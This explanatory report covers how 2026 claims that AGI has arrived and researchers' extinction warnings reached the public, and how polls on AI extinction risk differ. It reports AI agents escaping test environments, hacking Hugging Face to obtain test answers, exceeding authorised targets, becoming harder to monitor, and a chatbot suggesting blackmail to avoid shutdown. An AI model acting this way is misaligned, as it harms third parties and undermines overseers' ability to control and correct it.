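# Public belief in AGI and extinction risk from AI, and how it shapes what institutions plan

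## Background: AGI, existential risk and the path from public opinion to plans

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its mission as making AGI safe and beneficial, and in 2026 company leaders said that AGI had already arrived. Some researchers, including people who work at AI companies, think that more capable future systems could cause human extinction. Pollsters now ask the public about both AGI and extinction risk. Governments and companies write laws, set budgets and time product releases with advanced AI in mind. It is hard to establish how much public beliefs affect those decisions, partly because polls and headlines use several key words loosely.

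### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

The term AGI predates the current AI boom. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001.

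Nobody has agreed on a test. Burnell and colleagues, writing at Google DeepMind, propose scoring AI systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Their method yields a profile of strengths and weaknesses, with no single pass mark. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do set one: an AI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth 10%. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%, with zero for both models on storing new long-term memories. (Those scores are from 2025 and say little about current models.)

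OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their definition, so a system could take over most office work and still fail their memory tests. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using people as the standard at all, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. A claim that AGI exists can therefore be true on one definition and false on another, and a poll respondent who agrees with it may have either definition in mind or neither.

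Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A scientist who signed an October 2025 statement against building it gave a similar definition in Asia Times. Most arguments about extinction from AI concern superintelligence. AGI matters to these arguments mainly as a step towards superintelligence, because an AI that can do most intellectual work can presumably do AI research.

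The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that could cause the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroy most of its potential. Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes. The others are permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in an irremediably bad form; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently. Surveys of AI researchers often follow this broader idea and ask about extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Polls of the public usually ask a narrower question, about only extinction or "human survival".

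### Why researchers disagree about extinction

The case for alarm starts from the premise that humans dominate other species because of their mental abilities. People might be unable to control a system that outperformed them at every intellectual task. Such a system might also arrive quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity.

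An AI system could be dangerous even if nobody designed it to be malicious. Developers train AI models on goals that only approximate what they want, and a model can learn the wrong behavior even from a sensible goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a conflict between a system's goals and people's intentions "misalignment". They worry that a far more capable misaligned system would conceal its actions or resist shutdown.

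According to the same report, people could permanently lose control of AI only if three conditions held at once: AI systems had the ability to undermine human control, they had a propensity to use that ability, and people deployed them somewhere with enough access to do harm. Some sceptics think AI will never have the necessary abilities. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun disputes that AI would have a propensity to undermine control, arguing that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programs one in.

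Experiments have not settled the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded existing studies for validity and found loss of control only weakly plausible, which it attributes to immature testing methods rather than low risk. The international report found in February 2026 that models had shown rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities in laboratory settings but typically failed or got caught. The picture has since changed somewhat. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that it had realised this only afterwards.

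Expert estimates of the risk vary. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. The median answer was 5%, but a minority with much higher answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from individual researchers at the leading companies, which range from above 10% within a decade to a reported 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows down. These figures have different time limits and conditions, so ranking them makes little sense.

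Experts may disagree partly because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. But people who already find the danger credible are also more likely to read about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculative scenarios distract society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. AI Impacts, which runs the researcher survey, replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings about its methods have led people to underrate the results.

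### Awareness, belief, worry and salience

A headline saying that most people fear AI can be based on answers to different questions. A voter who has read that AI might wipe out humanity is aware of the risk. The voter may put the chance at one in twenty, which is a belief about likelihood, and may or may not feel worried by it. Salience is the weight people give an issue compared with other issues. If the same voter chooses a candidate entirely on rents and health care, AI has almost no salience for them, whatever they would tell a pollster about extinction.

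Salience is also the easiest of these to mismeasure, because a question that mentions AI prompts respondents to think about it. Pollsters can avoid this with an unprompted question, which asks people to name the most important problems in their own words and does not mention AI.

Kestin and Soares asked separately about awareness, risk estimates and priorities at a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 people in their main analysis put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or higher, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Yet 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so at least 36% agreed while putting the risk below 40%. These views are consistent, since people insure houses against fires they do not expect, but they show that agreement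 with such a statement is little guide to how likely someone thinks the harm is. How much people had already heard about the arguments was not significantly correlated with their risk estimates before the talk.

The levels apply only to the people in that room, because they chose to attend and the speaker, Soares, co-wrote the book. None of the questions measured salience, since respondents could agree that something should be a priority without giving anything up.

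Experts do not always worry most about the risks they consider most severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when the experts chose their top concerns, but 20th when they rated severity. Some of that gap may reflect who answered, because the experts chose their concerns from the full list but rated severity only for risks in their own fields.

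The most important distinction in public opinion may be between worry about AI and worry about extinction. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that existential risk is not a prominent concern for most people, who tend to worry more about concrete matters such as losing jobs. A poll showing widespread worry about AI may therefore mostly reflect worry about work.

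### From public claims to institutional plans

If public opinion shapes what institutions plan, it does so in several steps. A company leader or researcher makes a claim, or an AI system causes an incident, and journalists cover it. Some of the audience come to believe that a harm is likely, or to worry about it. The issue then becomes important enough to some of those people to affect how they vote, what they buy or where they work. Politicians and companies feel this pressure and change their plans. They might draft a bill, revise a budget, change whom they hire, delay a release or prepare for systems that do not exist yet. Journalists then cover the new plans, which may reassure people or alarm them further.

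The sequence can stop at any point. Journalists may ignore a claim, or people may worry about AI but vote based on other issues. A legislator may hear from worried constituents but side with a donor.

Institutions can also make plans without responding to public opinion. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI says it made this commitment because it fears a late race without time for adequate precautions. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the Charter to 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so public alarm can hardly explain it. Governments likewise act on expert advice. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain mandated the series that includes the international safety report, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count more than 100 AI experts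 among its contributors.

The influence of public opinion on policy is easy to overstate. One serious incident can alarm voters and regulators in the same week, so opinion and policy change together even though neither caused the other to change. Better evidence of influence would show that opinion shifted first, that decision-makers knew about the shift and cared, and that the plan differs from what expert advice, rivalry or the incident alone would have produced. Few studies of any policy area can show all of this, so a realistic aim is to judge how much of it the evidence supports in each case.

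### Open letters and statements, 2015 to 2023

Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that some people at the time were concerned about superintelligence, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

An open letter of 11 January 2015 helped make the subject respectable. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do", suggests that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and never mentions extinction. Its mildness probably helps explain why such a broad range of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists coverage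 by the BBC, CNBC and about a dozen other outlets. Four days after the letter, Musk announced $10 million for research grants to carry out its aims, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The institute had issued the letter after a conference on AI's future, and the money came from one of the signatories, so public pressure played little part in this early plan.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it had more than 100 million users by January 2023 (Murray, 2023). In February, a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife.

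The next letter, in March 2023, was far more confrontational. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Its signatories asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". A reader could therefore support the pause because of jobs or propaganda without considering extinction. The letter called for a verifiable pause but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how to verify it. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

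On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It left out earlier concerns about jobs and propaganda. The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that the government was "looking very carefully" at it.

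The companies' signatures drew suspicion almost at once, and on 2 June *The Atlantic* ran an article headlined "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". Critics suggested that the Statement was public relations, or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sceptics noted that a company gains when people think its products are more powerful than they are, and that signatories were still funding the research they warned about. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticised warnings about AI agency from people who had invested billions of dollars in AI companies. The executives do have a commercial motive, but it is a weaker explanation for why more than 100 professors of AI also signed. The motive has no bearing on whether the risk exists, though it could affect whether the public believes the warning.

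In July 2023 the pollster YouGov, working for the AI Policy Institute, asked 1,001 US voters whether they agreed with the Statement's exact wording, and 70% did, according to Kestin and Soares. When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates the same question in 2024, about 40% agreed. The two groups are too different for the drop to count as a trend, and neither percentage measures how many respondents would have brought up AI unasked.

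## What the public was told: claims that AGI has arrived and warnings of catastrophe

In 2026 company leaders told the public that AGI had arrived, and researchers at some of the same companies warned that AI might kill everyone. Both messages were most prominent in the first ten days of September. The AGI claims were about existing products and the warnings were mainly about a future superintelligence, so both could be true, but anyone who saw only the headlines could easily have missed the difference.

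### Claims that AGI has arrived

In the summer of 2025, technology leaders were playing down AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super-useful term". Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had predicted AGI within three to five years, was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the opposite view in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, released on 22 March 2026. "I think we've achieved AGI," he said. Jacobs (2026) explains in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang was answering a narrow question. Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could essentially do Huang's job, meaning start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked whether this was five, ten or twenty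 years away. Huang said it was possible now, and added that Fridman had said a billion dollars but not "forever".

Huang had in mind AI agents that create a social app or digital influencer that becomes an instant success. He said many people use such products for a couple of months and then lose interest. He put the odds of 100,000 of these agents building Nvidia at zero. He was therefore claiming that AI could create a company that is briefly very valuable, which is much less than most definitions of AGI require.

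On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports him saying that it had come in bits and pieces and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. Business Standard notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* that OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials.

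When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, explains that Brockman was referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft. Under that agreement, announcing AGI could have had commercial consequences for OpenAI. By September it apparently had none, so OpenAI risked little by making the announcement, which is therefore weak evidence that AGI has arrived. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI lost nothing by using it.

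Days before the launch, Altman told the Sources podcast that AGI was "at best" very poorly defined, and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. OpenAI's president and chief executive thus gave the public quite different accounts of the term within about a week.

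Huang returned to the subject on 6 September, writing "AGI has arrived" in a post on X congratulating OpenAI. This time he was not responding to anyone else's definition of AGI, and he did not give his own. The post, quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were coming. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* treats the post as an advertisement for those processors and adds that Huang had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. Brockman shared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning whether one counted from "this model, the last one, or the next one".

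### Why one system can both be AGI and not be AGI

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Huang's post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" because it offered neither evidence nor a definition. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus says Astra meets only one or two of the ten points in a definition he prefers.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and some of Astra's results are relevant to that definition. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. These scores show that Astra can do a good deal of office work with little supervision, but not that it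 outperforms people at most paid work, much of which isn't done on a computer.

A single test can support both answers. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. Astra scored 99.9% in a custom setup that let it keep its reasoning between moves. The standard test deletes that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies can be compared fairly. Astra scored 62.7% on that version according to Business Standard, or 66% according to Forlini. The custom setup is arguably closer to how a person plays, since people remember what they have just tried. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said that even the higher score does not prove AGI, because the environments, unlike the real world, are closed and follow fixed rules.

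A deeper disagreement is over what "general" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived years ago. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* explains his position by contrasting a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at one narrow task, with the earliest large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word in a text requires considerable knowledge of the world, so a system that masters language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made the case in an essay in 2023, when models were far weaker than Astra.

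Two researchers who worked on AGI before it was fashionable disagree with him. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn and reason better than people after reading much less. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. (By the Charter's standard Goertzel's experience might count in Astra's favour, since doing the same work faster is one way to outperform a person.)

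Agüera y Arcas also told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are wondering whether a machine is conscious. By his own definition, AGI arrived several years ago and hundreds of millions of people already use it. But a reader who takes AGI to mean superintelligence would take the headline "AGI has arrived" to mean that the technology the extinction warnings are about now exists.

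### Warnings and incidents

Many of the year's warnings drew on the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had already reported that an autonomous AI agent was behind the break-in. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, it added that its models had also accessed a few accounts on other public services, but that it had found nothing else as serious.

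The day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said of the breach that it was "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

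The incident is good evidence that current agents can get out of a test environment and do things nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that they would try to take power. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test, and it described them as focused on a rather narrow goal, solving the problem in front of them. But a system that breaks into another company to pass a test does not stay within the limits its developers set, and a more capable system with the same flaw could do more damage.

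OpenAI built a new test in response. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products, and Astra never did, The Tribune reports. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and Fried reports that the company called the decline serious. The improvement is encouraging, but good behaviour in a test is less reassuring when a model is harder to monitor. Altman said in the week of the launch that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

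In July more than 1,300 people working at frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. On the weekend after Astra's launch, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a communally edited German website earlier in the year. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) summarises the story.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

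Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) notes that most of the earlier criticism had been aimed at OpenAI, and that this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported some of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, replied that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

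Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and he published no calculation behind it. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of people losing control of AI with catastrophic results. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than that comparison suggests, because 10% is his lower limit and he expects the danger within ten years. He said in a follow-up post that current models pose a "low" risk and that he was worried about a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now".

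The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. Hubinger and Coxon agree with these experts about today's models but disagree about how soon much more dangerous ones might exist. Coxon thinks things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.

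People soon questioned the motives behind the warnings, as they had in 2023. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said she was shocked, but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" while Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes her and notes that Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. Marketing seems an unlikely explanation for these particular warnings. Coxon had just left the company, and Hubinger wrote that it has no plan for its central safety problem, which would be a strange way to advertise it. Hall's suspicion fits official company statements better, though those were calmer. In August Anthropic had assessed the risk of catastrophe from its models as low, while saying that it was less confident of this than before.

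### How the messages reached people

The September posts spread widely without help from any campaign. Coxon's thread drew tens of millions of views, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, and the BBC counted more than 10 million for Hubinger's first post.

Journalists tended to drop qualifications when they retold the story. Hubinger made his remark about current models in a separate post, and the Reuters article that later summarised his estimate for a general audience left the remark out. LBC, a British radio station, explained self-improving superintelligence as an AI agent's ability to recognise and fix problems in its own code, which would make it sound like a useful feature. Coverage of the AGI claims lost qualifications too. The headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says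 AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) fits Brockman's personal belief, but it leaves out his "might" and doesn't mention that there was no formal claim. Two days after Huang's post, Fox Business published *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

People who want the public to worry about extinction have also been building an audience. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI could eradicate humanity. Its ideas have spread beyond its readers, partly through an interview that one of the two gave to Hank Green, a popular YouTube presenter, and through talks such as the one at Harvard. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by the time the Inquirer wrote about it.

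Some groups now pay video creators to warn the public about the risk of catastrophe from AI. For about a decade, wealthy donors had funded efforts to persuade elite institutions that the risk was real, but those efforts did little to reach ordinary people. ControlAI, a British non-profit, is the clearest example of this change. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, according to the Inquirer. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

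Other groups train creators or pay for their projects. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they made in that time be about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

The way a warning is presented can affect the size of its audience more than its content does. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first, but it got 10 million views after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper.

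View counts are a poor measure of persuasion, because one person can watch several of these videos and someone who stops after a few seconds may still count as a viewer. Not all the videos mention extinction. Some explain how fast AI is improving, and one of the fellows, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs. Green took ControlAI's sponsorship but still leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us".

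A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September gives a better indication of reach. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and for more oversight and safety standards. (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among those who have written about slowing down.) That figure is high for a story about technology policy, but it probably overstates how closely people paid attention, because respondents can say they followed a story after seeing one headline. The question was also about the companies' calls for a slowdown, so it doesn't measure how many people had heard Hubinger's estimate or Brockman's claim.

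### What people understand by AGI

There is little direct evidence on what the public thinks AGI means. Surveys about AI in general suggest that many people would have trouble assessing a claim that AGI has arrived. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February what technology first came to mind when they thought about AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, and *What do Americans think AI is?* reports that 8% named robots and science fiction and 6% named generative AI or LLMs.

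Many people who use AI products don't know the vocabulary. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what LLM stands for, 34% knew and 48% were not sure. Even among daily AI users, only 41% knew. AGI may be better known because it appears in more headlines, but most people probably could not define it. The news coverage had not made Americans feel better informed about AI, either. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45% thought they knew a good amount or a great deal about it, compared with 47% in April 2025.

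More people have a view on whether AI can think as well as a human. In July YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens from an opt-in panel to compare AI's ability to think with the average person's. A third said AI was better, 25% said it was about the same and 29% said it was worse. So 58% of respondents thought AI at least matched the average person, about six weeks before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

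That 58% is not a measure of belief in AGI. Respondents rated AI above humans on factual questions, by 44% to 18%, but below them on creativity, by 37% to 25%, and a general intelligence would presumably need both. Some respondents must also have had an unusual idea of thinking, because at least a quarter did not say that AI thinks better than a toddler. (The share who said it thinks better exceeded the share who said it thinks worse by 45 percentage points.) And 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% that it thinks better than Joe Biden, but those answers probably depend a good deal on opinions of the two men.

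People answer very differently when the question is more demanding. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked people in Sweden when, if ever, AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. Most thought it would never happen, and only 12% expected it within ten years. Swedes may be more sceptical than Americans, and the survey came out more than a year before Astra. But the wording alone could explain much of the gap, since a person can easily believe that a chatbot is smarter than the average adult and still think no machine will ever do a nurse's job as well as a human.

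No published survey seems to isolate the effect of an AGI claim on how worried people are. Such a claim might worry people who take it as a sign that superintelligence is close, but it might reassure others who notice that their lives have not changed. An experiment could measure the effect by showing Brockman's statement to a random half of respondents and then asking everyone the same questions about risk. Comparing polls from before and after September 2026 is a poor substitute, because Coxon resigned five days after Astra's launch and two days after Huang's post, and any change in opinion could be a response to all three events.

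## How many people fear extinction from AI, and why polls disagree

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who feared extinction from AI ranged from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure. A Politico poll by the London firm Public First, summarised in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found a somewhat lower one. The figure in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) is less than half of Quinnipiac's. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the lowest, from a poll by the magazine The Argument.

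| Poll | Question and answers | Result | Respondents and dates (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Very, somewhat, not so, or not at all concerned | 73% very or somewhat concerned | US adults; released 30 September |
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity: almost certain, significant, moderate, very low or none | 63% at least a moderate risk | 2,064 US adults, online; 13–15 September |
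| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, in a list of possible harms | 33% high risk | 2,545 US adults; 9–13 October |
| The Argument, in Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | 3,008 registered voters; 29 May–3 June |

Timing may explain a little of the spread between polls. The Argument finished its interviews in early June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and Public First began its own five days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But the Quinnipiac and ABC figures differ by 40 points even though they came out only three weeks apart and both pollsters use random samples of adults, so most of that gap has to come from the questions.

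### Concern, possibility, risk and likelihood

Respondents can count as concerned in the Quinnipiac poll without thinking extinction is likely. The question is about "future" systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction. Someone who puts the odds of extinction at one in a hundred can honestly answer "somewhat concerned" because it would be so bad. "Concerned" is also ambiguous. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that respondents to a similar YouGov question might be reporting how probable they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it.

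People tend to state the result more strongly when they retell it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, is careful about wording but still describes the 73% who are concerned as people who "believe there is a risk". That is defensible, since few people worry about things they consider impossible, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk is. The International Business Times headline *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) uses "fear", which suits the 38% who were very concerned better than the 35% who were somewhat concerned.

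Some of those concerned may not have had a rogue superintelligence in mind. In the same poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A respondent thinking of an engineered virus could easily be among the 73%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from the same month. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. That result is not comparable with the four in the table, because harm to people covers far more than extinction.

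Public First asked how great the risk was. Its 63% combines the 17% who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Respondents weren't told what probability "moderate" meant. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". But people who called the risk very low presumably also think AI could do it, so taken literally, the share should be higher. Jain also uses "could", to describe the 25% of voters who had called extinction likely. A reader who compared only the two summaries would think the polls had found 63% and 25% holding the same opinion.

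Without the people who chose "moderate", Politico's figure drops to 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC poll. The ABC figure probably combines two answers too, since the Taiwanese news report 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展* describes the risk as "high or very high". Respondents also rated extinction alongside more familiar harms: 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of growing economic inequality. Extinction may have seemed remote by comparison, and some people who would have called it a high risk on its own may have rated it lower.

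The word "likely" in The Argument's result sets a higher bar again. A voter who thinks AI has a one in five chance of killing everyone could reasonably call that a high risk without calling it likely. The six-point gap between this poll and ABC's is small enough that it could also be due to the four months between the polls, or to the difference between registered voters and all adults.

The strongest answers in the four polls are much closer together than the headline figures: 38% of respondents were very concerned, 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty, 33% saw a high risk and 27% thought extinction likely. Between a quarter and two fifths of Americans would probably tell a pollster that extinction from AI is a serious prospect, and perhaps another third would say it is possible or somewhat worrying. This assumes that roughly the same people give the strong answer whatever the wording,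 which nobody seems to have tested.

Concern is similarly common in other countries. Public First put its question to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% in every country saw at least a moderate risk. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, the share was close to two thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada, so it must have been lower in Germany and Spain. Americans were more likely to choose the extreme answer, with 17% saying "almost certain", compared with an average of 12% across all six countries, which implies about 11% across the other five.

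### Five figures from one month

Polls from the spring of 2023 are easier to compare, because pollsters asked Americans different questions about extinction within weeks of each other. In April, YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Later that month, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults and adjusted the results to match the US population. It estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, 9% thought so within 10 years, and 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction.

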